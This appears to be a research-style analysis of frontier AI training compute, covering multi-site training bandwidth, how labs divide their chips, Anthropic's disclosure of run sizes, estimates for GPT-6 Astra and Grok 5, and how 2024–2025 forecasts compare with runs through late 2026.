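A petabit is 10^15 bits. By Epoch's figures, one pair of optical fibers carries about 51 trillion bits a second, so the link needs 22 pairs. With the smaller batch and steps of 2.6 seconds, it needs about 3.5 petabits a second, or 68 pairs. Either number fits in one standard cable, which has 144 pairs. Burying 1,000 km of cable costs about $53 million, compared with roughly $31 billion for Abilene. Companies can also start sending gradients before they finish computing a step, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

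Epoch AI worked out a larger case, training a 72-trillion-parameter model across 23 sites that draw 10 GW in total. The run would need 6 petabits a second over a 4,800 km network, which would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch's older study, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, considered links of 4 to 20 petabits a second.

#### Sending less data

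DiLoCo, which Google's failure-tolerant system builds on, needs much less bandwidth because each site trains on its own for a number of steps before combining its changes with those from other sites. In the newer version, the sites exchange a small part of the model at each step, so the traffic is steady.

Google calculated the link speed needed to keep chips computing 90 percent of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model at two data centers. With one-second steps, ordinary data parallelism needed 104 gigabits a second, while Decoupled DiLoCo needed 1.7. Sending 4 bits per number instead of 16 reduced this to 0.43 and raised the loss by 0.09 percent in a test on a smaller model. Sending 2 bits raised the loss by 32 percent, so there is little left to gain from using fewer bits.

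Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Training was about as fast as in a single data center and more than ten times faster than with ordinary data parallelism. The latter advantage would be smaller for a planned frontier run that reserved extra bandwidth, which Google hadn't done for this test.

#### What combining sites could add

If OpenAI could use all of Abilene, Fairwater Atlanta and the first two buildings of Fairwater Wisconsin in February 2027, it would have about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a 100-day run would use about 9.2×10^27 FLOP. Staying on the trend would require 6.4×10^27 to 1.6×10^28 FLOP by May 2027. This run would fall within that range, but a run at Abilene alone would fall well short.

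The two Fairwater sites alone would reach about 5.7×10^27 FLOP, slightly below the range. Adding Abilene would be harder, because Oracle owns the chips there and Microsoft's announced network links only Fairwater sites. All three sites would also have to stop most of their other work for 100 days.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power. Long links between sites can fail, and working across several sites complicates checkpointing and scheduling. Reinforcement learning (RL) is easier to distribute, because chips can generate many of the model's attempts without constantly exchanging gradients. A company could therefore keep pretraining at one site and use others mainly for RL.

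### The largest runs so far

xAI reported jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 around the release of Grok 3, the highest chip count backed by a company statement. It isn't clear whether one training run used them all. Meta's test on 98,000 H100s is better documented, but it was short and didn't produce a finished model.

GPT-6 Astra is probably the largest known case by computing capacity. Its reported 100,000 or more Blackwell chips are equivalent to at least 250,000 H100s. Abilene has about 400,000 Blackwells and Colossus 2 the equivalent of about 590,000, so a run that used all of either site would need roughly four to six times Astra's reported minimum. The fourfold increase from GPT-4's 25,000 chips to Astra's 100,000 took about four years.

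## How much of a company's compute goes to its largest run

OpenAI had far more chips than it reportedly used for GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. OpenAI reportedly used a minimum of about 250,000 H100-equivalents for Astra, or 15 percent of that total.

A company uses its other chips to answer customers' requests, run experiments and generate training data. SpaceXAI also rents many of its chips to competitors. A run that took over a whole gigawatt site would displace some of this work, so the company would have to expect the run to be worth more than the work it displaced.

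### What the spending figures show

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. This combines a reported $3 billion for training models with roughly $2 billion that Epoch infers for research hardware, so it covers both final training runs and experiments. Epoch's illustrative cost for pretraining GPT-4.5 is $200 million, or 4 percent of the total. Elsewhere in the same article, Epoch expects the cost to be slightly below Grok 4's $500 million, or nearly 10 percent. By either figure, at least nine-tenths of the money went to other models and experiments.

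Anthropic's largest runs probably take a small share too. The company spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Less than a third of that went on serving customers, which leaves about $6 billion or more for everything else. xAI spent about $500 million to train Grok 4 with 5×10^26 FLOP. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP, which most of Anthropic's 2026 models didn't exceed, would cost about $100 million, or less than 2 percent of the $6 billion. Anthropic rents most of its chips and may pay more than xAI did, but even at twice the price the share would be under 4 percent.

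In September 2026, Anthropic published some figures on how it divides its compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents compute allocation as one of three things the public should be able to track. The company chose it partly because outsiders can verify compute more easily than most other inputs to research, according to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026).

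IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that about 6 percent of Anthropic's R&D compute went to safety research during one week in July, or 12 percent counting only research done by AI. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capabilities. The figures don't separate final runs from experiments, and one week of data is weak evidence about runs that last for months.

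In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean propose that companies regularly publish how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. Their example, which uses invented numbers, shows 64 percent of compute going to capabilities R&D (research that makes models more capable), 19 percent serving customers and 7 percent sitting idle. Even this format would combine final training runs and experiments in one category.

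The leading developers also use only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute operating at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The total is probably still less than half with the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included. Astra's reported minimum is under 2 percent of the world's roughly 16 million H100-equivalents, so the chips for much larger runs exist, but they are spread among many owners and uses.

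### Serving a larger model

Doubling a model's active parameters roughly doubles the cost of serving it on the same chips.

When developers quadruple training compute, they can split the increase evenly by doubling both the parameters and the training tokens. A 100-day run on all of Abilene would use about 170 times GPT-4's training compute. With an even split, the model would have 13 times as many active parameters as one trained the same way with GPT-4's compute, and it would need 13 times as much compute to produce an answer of the same length.

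For a popular model, serving soon takes more arithmetic than pretraining did. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as serving, so the totals are equal once the model has processed three times as many tokens in serving as it trained on. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens reaches that point after serving about 60 trillion.

High serving costs are a better reason to avoid very large models than to avoid very large training runs. A company can avoid some of these costs by using a very large run to train a smaller model on more data, though the loss will be somewhat higher than if it split the compute evenly between model size and data. It can also use distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one and serving only the smaller model.

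Serving customers also competes with training for chips. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, more than five dollars for every dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. If it turned customers away to free up chips for a run, it could lose several times what the chips cost. The ratio is an average, so an additional dollar of serving compute may bring in less. But Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting GPUs rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May, which suggests that buyers wanted more chips than were available.

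### Why experiments compete with the final run

Researchers test new methods on smaller models before using them in a final run. If a company gave all its chips to one run for 100 days, this work would stop, and the company would know less when it planned the next model.

Experiments become more valuable as AI speeds up the researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this model, which he takes from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

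software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

Suppose AI tools have the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers. With the same compute, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast (4^0.55). An additional chip for experiments then adds about 2.1 times as much progress as it did before the tools arrived, so the company has a reason to move chips into experiments. If the company also quadruples its R&D compute, progress becomes four times as fast.

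Tadepalli applies this to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems, that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. He argues that Anthropic would have increased its R&D compute in step with its researchers' speed, and that accounting for that increase reduces AI's share to less than half. His argument is an inference about incentives, and Anthropic hasn't published how much compute its experiments use. If he is right, experiments have been taking up much of the company's new capacity.

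### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Most of a run's RL can happen away from the main site. For the 27-trillion-parameter model in the earlier two-site example, sending a new copy (432 trillion bits) to another site once an hour requires an average of 120 gigabits a second. Exchanging gradients during pretraining requires about 9,000 times as much. The other site sends back the model's attempts, which are mostly text and much smaller than the model.

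Attempts from an outdated copy are less useful, so a company may want to update the copies more often. Updating them every minute would take 7.2 terabits a second, still only about 1/150 of what pretraining needs.

In Reflection's RL run, four or five chips generated attempts for every chip that updated the model, so about 80 percent of the chips could have been at other sites. Generating attempts also suits chips that serve customers during the day and are used less at night. A company could increase its largest run's compute this way without dedicating any site entirely to it.

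Generating synthetic data, which is training text written by a model, is just as easy to spread out. If the generating model is the same size as the one being trained, generation adds about a third to the arithmetic. If it is five times as large, generation takes ten operations for every six used in training. Companies can reuse the data for several models, but they still need chips to produce it.

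### Renting chips to competitors

SpaceXAI has leased out much of the compute it could have used for training. Its first agreement with Anthropic covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. For comparison, OpenAI reportedly spent about $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Taking the leased chips back for a 100-day run would cost SpaceXAI up to $4.1 billion in lost rent, about eight times what Grok 4 cost to train.

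Forlini reports that Anthropic made a series of agreements with SpaceX between May and October 2026, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Spread evenly from May 2026, that is about $33 billion a year, more than twice the maximum for the first agreement.

Leasing divides the largest sites among several companies, though Anthropic can still train on the chips it rents. Anthropic also warns in its stock-market filing that its other main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could "prioritize their own compute needs".

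To depend less on them, Anthropic has started Anthropic Direct, a program to lease data centers that partners set up for it. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years. This should make it easier to reserve a site for one run, but Anthropic began signing the agreements only around the end of September 2026.

### What a constant share would produce

If a company's total compute grows fast enough, its largest run can keep setting records without taking a larger share of that compute. OpenAI's total grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Epoch AI thinks another fourfold increase is likely in 2026.

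The table shows what OpenAI could have trained with 15 percent of its chips, roughly Astra's reported minimum. Each run starts at the end of the year and lasts 100 days, at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. The last column gives the share of chips needed to reach the trend's lower edge.

| Start of run | OpenAI's H100-equivalents | Compute from 15% (FLOP) | Trend when the run ends (FLOP) | Share needed |
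|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 100,000 | 5.1×10^25 | 9.0×10^25 to 1.1×10^26 | 26% |
| End of 2024 | 400,000 | 2.1×10^26 | 3.6×10^26 to 5.7×10^26 | 26% |
| End of 2025 | 1.7 million | 8.7×10^26 | 1.4×10^27 to 2.9×10^27 | 25% |
| End of 2026 (projected) | 6.8 million | 3.5×10^27 | 5.7×10^27 to 1.4×10^28 | 25% |

The run at the end of 2026 would use seven times as much compute as Grok 4, about as much as all of Abilene could supply in 100 days. That would still be about 40 percent below the lower edge of the trend. If the largest run gets a constant share of total compute, and that total grows fourfold a year, the run grows as fast as the slower version of the trend but does not close the gap.

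OpenAI would have needed about a quarter of its chips to reach the lower edge in each of these years. That is a large share, but only half of what Josh You called "pretty irresponsible". The slowdown after GPT-4 therefore probably had as much to do with how OpenAI chose to use its chips as with how many it had. This calculation assumes that a quarter of the chips could work together, which would have been harder when the chips were older models at scattered sites.

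Anthropic's spending is growing even faster. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that it reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so Anthropic's budget should buy about 5.2 times as much compute each year and OpenAI's about 3.9 times. Higher rental prices in 2026 may have offset some of the gain in cost-effectiveness.

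At $1 billion per 10^27 FLOP, a run at the trend's lower edge in April 2027 would cost about $5.7 billion. That is roughly a seventh of the $40 billion or so that Anthropic now spends on compute each year, so cost alone wouldn't prevent the company from returning to the trend.

This growth can't continue indefinitely, because companies can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their chips each year while the world total triples. Their share would reach about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent within five. The limit should therefore matter little for runs in 2027.

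### Voluntary delays

A company may also hold back a large run because it isn't confident the model would be safe. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for governments and AI companies to slow development together. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the October filing that Anthropic wouldn't slow down on its own.

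A month later, Anthropic announced that it had done so, at least briefly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes voluntary steps the company had taken. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the main one, which was to delay pretraining Anthropic's next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the parameters, which someone could steal). He said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay.

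Amodei announced a delay for one model, a narrower decision than the title of StanislavKrym's post suggests. He still considers a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". During the delay, Anthropic can use the chips for experiments, customers or RL.

Over six weeks, the compute required by the trend grows a modest 17 to 20 percent, about as much as it would if a site opened six weeks late. The size of the run probably matters more. Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the delayed model's pretraining will use about 1.5×10^27 FLOP. That would be around a quarter of the trend's lower edge in April 2027, and a third of the edge in February, when a 100-day run begun in November would have ended. RL would add compute, but the total would have to triple to reach even the February edge.

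Competition makes a longer delay by any one company unlikely. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve itself, which gives the company a strong reason to keep training.

OpenAI has expressed similar views. Wheatley links to a September report that Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that OpenAI "also wants to pace". Supporting a joint slowdown commits a company to little until the others agree to it, so these statements are weaker evidence of restraint than a postponed run would be.

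A limit on how companies divide their compute would have a larger effect. Larsen and Dean propose capping capabilities R&D at 15 percent of each company's compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. Under the cap, OpenAI could still train with 3.5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days (the last row of the table), but only by stopping all its other capabilities research. If it kept half the allowance for experiments, its largest run would be about 1.7×10^27 FLOP, less than a third of what it would need by April 2027 to stay on trend.

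## What the largest runs of 2025 and 2026 used

The largest training run with a published estimate is still Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. xAI released it in July 2025, before any of the new sites had reached a gigawatt. Since then, the leading companies have published very little about the size of their runs. The main exceptions are a statement from Anthropic about Claude, a reported chip count for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and remarks by Elon Musk about Grok 5.

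### Estimates for the models of 2025

Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025 and doesn't include Grok 4. The table shows six models from 2025, with Epoch's confidence labels.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate | Epoch's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 4.6×10^26 | Training time, hardware, and statements from xAI and Musk | High-precision |
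| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5×10^26 | Comparison with other models; probable range 5×10^25 to 2×10^26 | Speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4×10^25 | Apparently benchmark scores | Low-precision |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2×10^25 | Parameters and tokens, while Meta was still training it | High-precision |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0×10^25 | Comparison with earlier Claude models | Speculative |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4×10^25 | Anthropic's comments on its cost; range 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26 | Low-precision |

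The two largest runs on record, Grok 3 and Grok 4, are both xAI's and are far above the rest. Epoch's figure for Grok 4 can be roughly checked against the hardware at Colossus 1. xAI had 200,000 chips there by February 2025 and released the model five months later. If every chip had worked on Grok 4 for those five months at 40 percent utilization, the total would be about 1.0×10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic. At 11 percent, the company-wide average later reported for xAI, it would be about 2.8×10^26. Epoch's figure falls between the two.

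Some have suggested that xAI had already completed a run of 10^27 FLOP by late 2025, a claim Transformer called dubious. Reaching that total with Grok 4 alone would have taken nearly every chip on the site for five months. That total would have been easier to reach if xAI built Grok 4 on Grok 3 and counted the compute for both.

Epoch's usual fallback, estimating training compute from benchmark scores, works badly for models newer than these. Epoch doesn't use it for reasoning models, which also spend a lot of compute when they answer. The method also overestimates the compute of newer models, because better training methods produce higher scores from the same compute. Epoch gave this as its reason for not using the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Some estimates for older models were also far off, such as the one for DeepSeek-V2, which was 4.6×10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0×10^24.

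Data on training compute is therefore scarcest for the models that matter most here. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that half the models in a chart of training compute have no estimate, and that existing estimates can be off by as much as a factor of 30. No model in her timeline of leading models has a figure published by its developer, and almost none from the past year has even an outside estimate. "The largest known run" means the largest run that outsiders have been able to estimate.

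### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that these models included some that set new performance records. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, posted the same figure that day, adding that many of the models had used far less and that people generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic needs. According to backslashN, he then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

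This is the best evidence available about any leading company's runs in 2026, because Anthropic knows the true numbers. Those numbers are small compared with what the new clusters can do. At 40 percent utilization, Stargate Abilene could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days. Spread over 100 days, the same total would take about 12,000 Blackwell chips, or 3 percent of the site. Training compute growing four to five times a year from GPT-4's level would have reached 10^26 FLOP in the spring of 2024.

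The statement also casts doubt on some of the 2025 estimates. Epoch's figure for Claude Opus 4 is higher than the compute most of the 2026 models used, even though Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, according to You. Anthropic's typical run may have stopped growing while the extra compute went to experiments and customers, or Opus 4 may have used less compute than Epoch thought, or both. The second explanation would fit McCandlish's remark and the lower part of Epoch's range.

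Kaplan attributes recent gains more to algorithmic progress than to compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any one run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research. It would still need a great deal of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. If he is right, a company could stay competitive with training runs far below the trend, so its competitiveness is not evidence of a large run.

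Anthropic had reasons to publish the figure, which makes the company look efficient as it prepares to sell shares and supports its case for stricter regulation. Since June, it has wanted the compute threshold for regulating large developers' models lowered from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He also acknowledged that publishing the figure hurts Anthropic competitively. I see no strong reason to doubt the figure, though outsiders can't check it.

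It is much less informative about other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' numbers but believes it trains more efficiently than they do. If so, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI may have used considerably more compute for comparable models.

### What the statement leaves open

"Most" allows exceptions, and those could be the models that matter for the trend. Anthropic releases models in several sizes, from Haiku at the small end to Fable and Mythos at the top. The smaller models could make up most of the year's releases even if every Fable and Mythos model used more than 10^26 FLOP.

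The statement also covers only released models. Charts in Kaplan's post include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, and the November one is the strongest Anthropic uses internally. He didn't give their training compute.

It also isn't clear how Anthropic counts compute for a model that continues an earlier one. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI probably keep pretraining existing models and release several versions along the way. He suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may also have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. If it did, including the larger model's compute would make the total for Opus 4.8 much higher.

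#### Nesov's revised guesses

Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models used about 3×10^26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic. After the disclosure, he lowered his guess for how many active parameters they have from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for the number of training tokens per active parameter from 120 to 60. The usual rule for pretraining then gives:

6 × (4.5×10^11) × (60 × 4.5×10^11) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

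He also now assumes 16-bit arithmetic. The new total is about a quarter of the old one, and about 25,000 H100s could have done the work instead of 50,000.

Anthropic's prices kept him from assuming a much smaller model. With a quarter of the compute and the old ratio of tokens to parameters, the model would have half as many active parameters and be much cheaper to serve. To match his estimate of Anthropic's profit margins, he would have to assume that its chips ran at about 30 percent of capacity when serving customers, rather than the 60 to 70 percent he had used before. He instead assumed fewer tokens per parameter, which allows a larger model for the same training compute, and settled on about 40 percent of capacity.

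Nesov's new guess for pretraining only just fits the disclosure, leaving at most 2.7×10^25 FLOP for RL, or 37 percent of the pretraining total. If RL had come to use as much compute as pretraining, as its growth in 2025 suggested it soon would, the whole run would have used about 1.5×10^26 FLOP. So either these models used less compute for RL than for pretraining, Nesov's guess is still too high, or some of the models are among the exceptions.

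He thinks Mythos and Fable may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and Opus 5.5 probably did too. He uses 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0, but only as an assumption in an argument about how much compute a dangerous model needs. He guesses that Fable 5.2 is the same model with more training. He thinks the strongest internal model may be a new one whose gains come from better training methods, equivalent to about three times as much compute, rather than from a much bigger run. He expects the big increase to come with the model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed to January.

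These are guesses by someone outside the company, and the disclosure has shown how far off such guesses can be. Still, even Nesov, who used to expect larger runs than he does now, doesn't place any existing Claude model near the trend.

### GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Grok 5

The only public clue to GPT-6 Astra's training compute is the reported minimum of 100,000 Blackwell chips. At 40 percent utilization, that many chips could do about 9×10^26 operations in 100 days, or 1.7×10^27 in 8-bit arithmetic. At the 14 percent that Reflection averaged, 60 days would give only 1.8×10^26. Astra could therefore be smaller than Grok 4 or more than three times as large. The 9×10^26 estimate would make it the largest run so far, but it depends on assumptions that OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

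Even less is known about Gemini 4. Epoch's list has no figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two generations earlier, only a judgment that it probably took more than 10^25 FLOP. Google's three campuses in central Ohio had about 520,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026, enough for a training run of roughly 1.8×10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. Google can also train across more campuses, so this isn't a firm upper limit, and there is no public evidence that Gemini 4 came close to it.

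An April blog post by alby13 (2026) reports remarks by Musk about training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. The largest model would have 10 trillion parameters, 20 times as many as Grok 4.20, and its pretraining would take about two months. The site was training seven models at once.

Musk's numbers allow two rough estimates of Grok 5's pretraining compute. If an eighth of the parameters were active, as Nesov assumes for Opus 4, and SpaceXAI used 60 to 120 tokens for each active parameter, pretraining would take 5.6×10^26 to 1.1×10^27 FLOP. Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100-equivalents that spring, and using all of them for 60 days at 40 percent utilization would give a similar maximum of 1.1×10^27. Because six other models were training at the same time, Grok 5 would have had to use less compute or train for longer. SpaceXAI could have used more compute after June, when the site doubled in size, and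 RL would add to either total. But these estimates rely on a plan reported on a personal blog, and Musk's plans change often.

### How far the runs are below the trend

The table compares the figures with growth of four to five times a year from GPT-4's release. Only the first row is a published estimate of a run's compute.

| Run | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Trend at release (FLOP) | Shortfall |
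|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5×10^26 | 5.1×10^26 to 8.5×10^26 | 1 to 1.7 times |
| Claude Fable 5 (Nesov's supposition) | June 2026 | 3×10^26 | 1.8×10^27 to 3.7×10^27 | 6 to 12 times |
| GPT-6 Astra (calculated from chips) | September 2026 | 9×10^26 | 2.6×10^27 to 5.6×10^27 | 3 to 6 times |

In December 2026, a run on the trend would use 3.6×10^27 to 8.4×10^27 FLOP, which is 7 to 17 times Grok 4's compute and 4 to 9 times the middle figure for Astra. Known runs are therefore at roughly a tenth of the trend level, or about a year and a half of growth behind. The gap has opened since Grok 4 because there is no good evidence of a much larger run.

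Secrecy could explain part of this. If OpenAI trained Astra in 8-bit arithmetic without losing utilization, the December shortfall would be only a factor of two to five. If it also used twice the reported minimum number of chips, the run would have taken about 3.5×10^27 FLOP, almost enough to reach the lower edge. Either assumption could be true, but there is no evidence for them, and faster arithmetic usually lowers utilization.

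A completely unknown run could have closed the gap to the trend, but only by using most of a very large site or combining several sites, and no company is known to have done either in 2026. A 100-day run had to start in late August to finish by early December. In that time, all of Colossus 2 could have done 3.8×10^27 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, just above the trend's lower edge, but SpaceXAI was sharing the site with other companies. Fairwater Atlanta could have done about 2.6×10^27, or twice that in 8-bit arithmetic if utilization stayed the same.

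Unreleased models explain little of the slowdown, because the trend dates models by their release and one secret run wouldn't restore growth across the ten largest models. Epoch AI had extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027. Its list to mid-2025 has figures above that level for only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and Grok 4 is a third such model. Many others may have passed that level since, without their developers publishing enough for an estimate. But most 2026 models from Anthropic, a leading developer, are now known to be below it.

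The companies could settle most of this quickly. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argues that companies should have to publish the training compute they already track, and Ritchie thinks they could do it within a day. A single total per model would be a big improvement, but to make totals comparable, companies would also need to state the number format and whether the total includes earlier versions and any larger model used as a teacher.

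## Published projections for 2026 and 2027

Most forecasts from 2024 and 2025 implied that the largest run of 2026 would use between 1×10^27 and 1×10^28 FLOP. The middle estimate for GPT-6 Astra is 9×10^26 FLOP, and there is no good public evidence of a larger run. The forecasters were fairly accurate about how many chips companies would have, but they greatly overestimated how much of that capacity would go into one run.

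### Forecasts from Epoch AI and AI 2027

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined the physical limits on training and concluded that a run of about 2×10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would be feasible by 2030. This figure is a limit for 2030 rather than a prediction for 2026 or 2027, so its accuracy can't be judged yet.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, predicted individual runs. His forecast is a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research during 2027, and it uses OpenAI as the model for a leading company. For a run from April 2026 to March 2027, Dean assumed that the world would have 38 million H100-equivalents, that the company would use 14 percent of them, and that 36 percent of the company's share would go to training. That makes 1.9 million H100-equivalents. At 30 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, a year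 of training gives:

1.9 million × 10^15 × 0.30 × (3.15×10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.8×10^28 FLOP

Dean rounded this to 2×10^28. He expected post-training to take about 60 percent of training compute in 2026, leaving roughly 8×10^27 for pretraining. He also forecast a run of 1×10^27 ending in May 2025 and one of 4×10^27 ending in February 2026. He called his estimates of chip production and ownership "informed", but his breakdown of how the company would use its chips "a best guess".

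A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected three inputs to the compute used in the largest training run. In the median scenario, each year spending on the run's cluster triples, hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.3 times, and the run gets 13 percent longer, starting from 100 days. Multiplied together, these rates imply that compute grows about 4.4 times a year, close to the 4.6 that Epoch reports.

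In that scenario, the first model above 10^27 FLOP appears in 2026 and the first above 10^28 in 2028. The largest run would therefore use about 1×10^27 to 2×10^27 FLOP at the end of 2026, and 5×10^27 to 1×10^28 a year later. If investment stalled after companies finished the clusters already under construction, the first run above 10^28 wouldn't come until 2029. In the most aggressive scenario, it would come in 2027.

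Epoch also estimated that all the notable training runs of 2026 in its median scenario would together need about 1 GW, with the largest run doing about a fifth of the computation. The forecast therefore did not depend on a company giving a whole gigawatt site to one model.

Epoch mainly set out to count models, and it expected about 80 to be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by 2028. Another forecast from 2025 gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Neither forecast can be checked properly while developers keep their compute secret.

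In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It argued that the savings from post-training couldn't last, so it expected training compute to return to its earlier trend, "though perhaps not for long".

### Nesov's revisions

Since at least 2024, Vladimir Nesov has published and repeatedly revised estimates for the largest training runs. In December 2024, he expected gigawatt training systems built in 2025 to start producing models trained with 5×10^27 FLOP in 2026. He also thought companies might each spend $150 billion on larger systems, built in 2026 and 2027, that could train a model with 5×10^28 FLOP. He expected these to be ready for training only by 2028, or perhaps late 2027.

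By spring 2025, *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* gave a figure of about 4×10^27 FLOP for 2026, based on the 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips planned for Stargate Abilene. Nesov was estimating what the site could do in one long training run, not predicting that OpenAI would use it that way.

That spring, a news report said Abilene would have only 16,000 GB200s by the summer. Nesov concluded that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute probably wouldn't come out in 2025, and that OpenAI would give the name GPT-5 to something else. He soon decided that the site would have many more chips than the report suggested, but he was right about GPT-5.

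Nesov also noticed that limited memory could keep models small even when companies had enough chips to train larger ones. A large model answers quickly only if it fits in a few groups of fast-linked chips. An H100 server, which is one such group, has about 0.6 terabytes of memory, while a GB200 rack has 14. Companies relying on Nvidia chips couldn't serve very large models efficiently until they had installed enough of the new racks. This helps explain the small runs of 2025 better than those of late 2026, when the racks were much more common.

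Nesov estimated that the largest models of 2026 would be trained with 1.3×10^27 FLOP on about 300 MW of chips. For 2027, he expected 6×10^27 FLOP on a gigawatt of chips. He assumed 8-bit arithmetic for both figures.

The 2027 figure was a reduction from his 4×10^27 for Abilene, despite the larger number, because 6×10^27 in 8-bit arithmetic takes the same hardware and time on Blackwell chips as 3×10^27 in 16-bit. He had also moved his projection for a run of this size from 2026 to 2027.

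He made his latest revision in a reply to backslashN, after Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models. He cut his estimate for the 2027 model by a factor of four, to about 1.5×10^27 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run uses Blackwell chips, as his earlier calculation assumed, the change in number format accounts for a factor of two. The remaining factor of two implies fewer chips or a shorter run. At 40 percent utilization, a run of this size would use about 43 percent of Abilene for 100 days.

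### The forecasts on a common basis

The table converts the 8-bit figures to the number of 16-bit operations the same chips could have done in the same time. Epoch's projection doesn't depend on one number format, so its figures are unchanged.

| Forecast | Run | Published figure (FLOP) | In 16-bit operations | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, December 2024 | 2026 | 5×10^27 | 5×10^27 | Pretraining that a gigawatt system could do |
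| Dean, April 2025 | Ending February 2026 | 4×10^27 | 4×10^27 | Expected run, including post-training |
| Dean, April 2025 | Ending March 2027 | 2×10^28 | 2×10^28 | Expected run, including post-training |
| Nesov, spring 2025 | 2026 | 4×10^27 | 4×10^27 | Pretraining that Abilene could do |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | End of 2026 | 1×10^27 to 2×10^27 | Unchanged | Median projection |
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | End of 2027 | 5×10^27 to 1×10^28 | Unchanged | Median projection |
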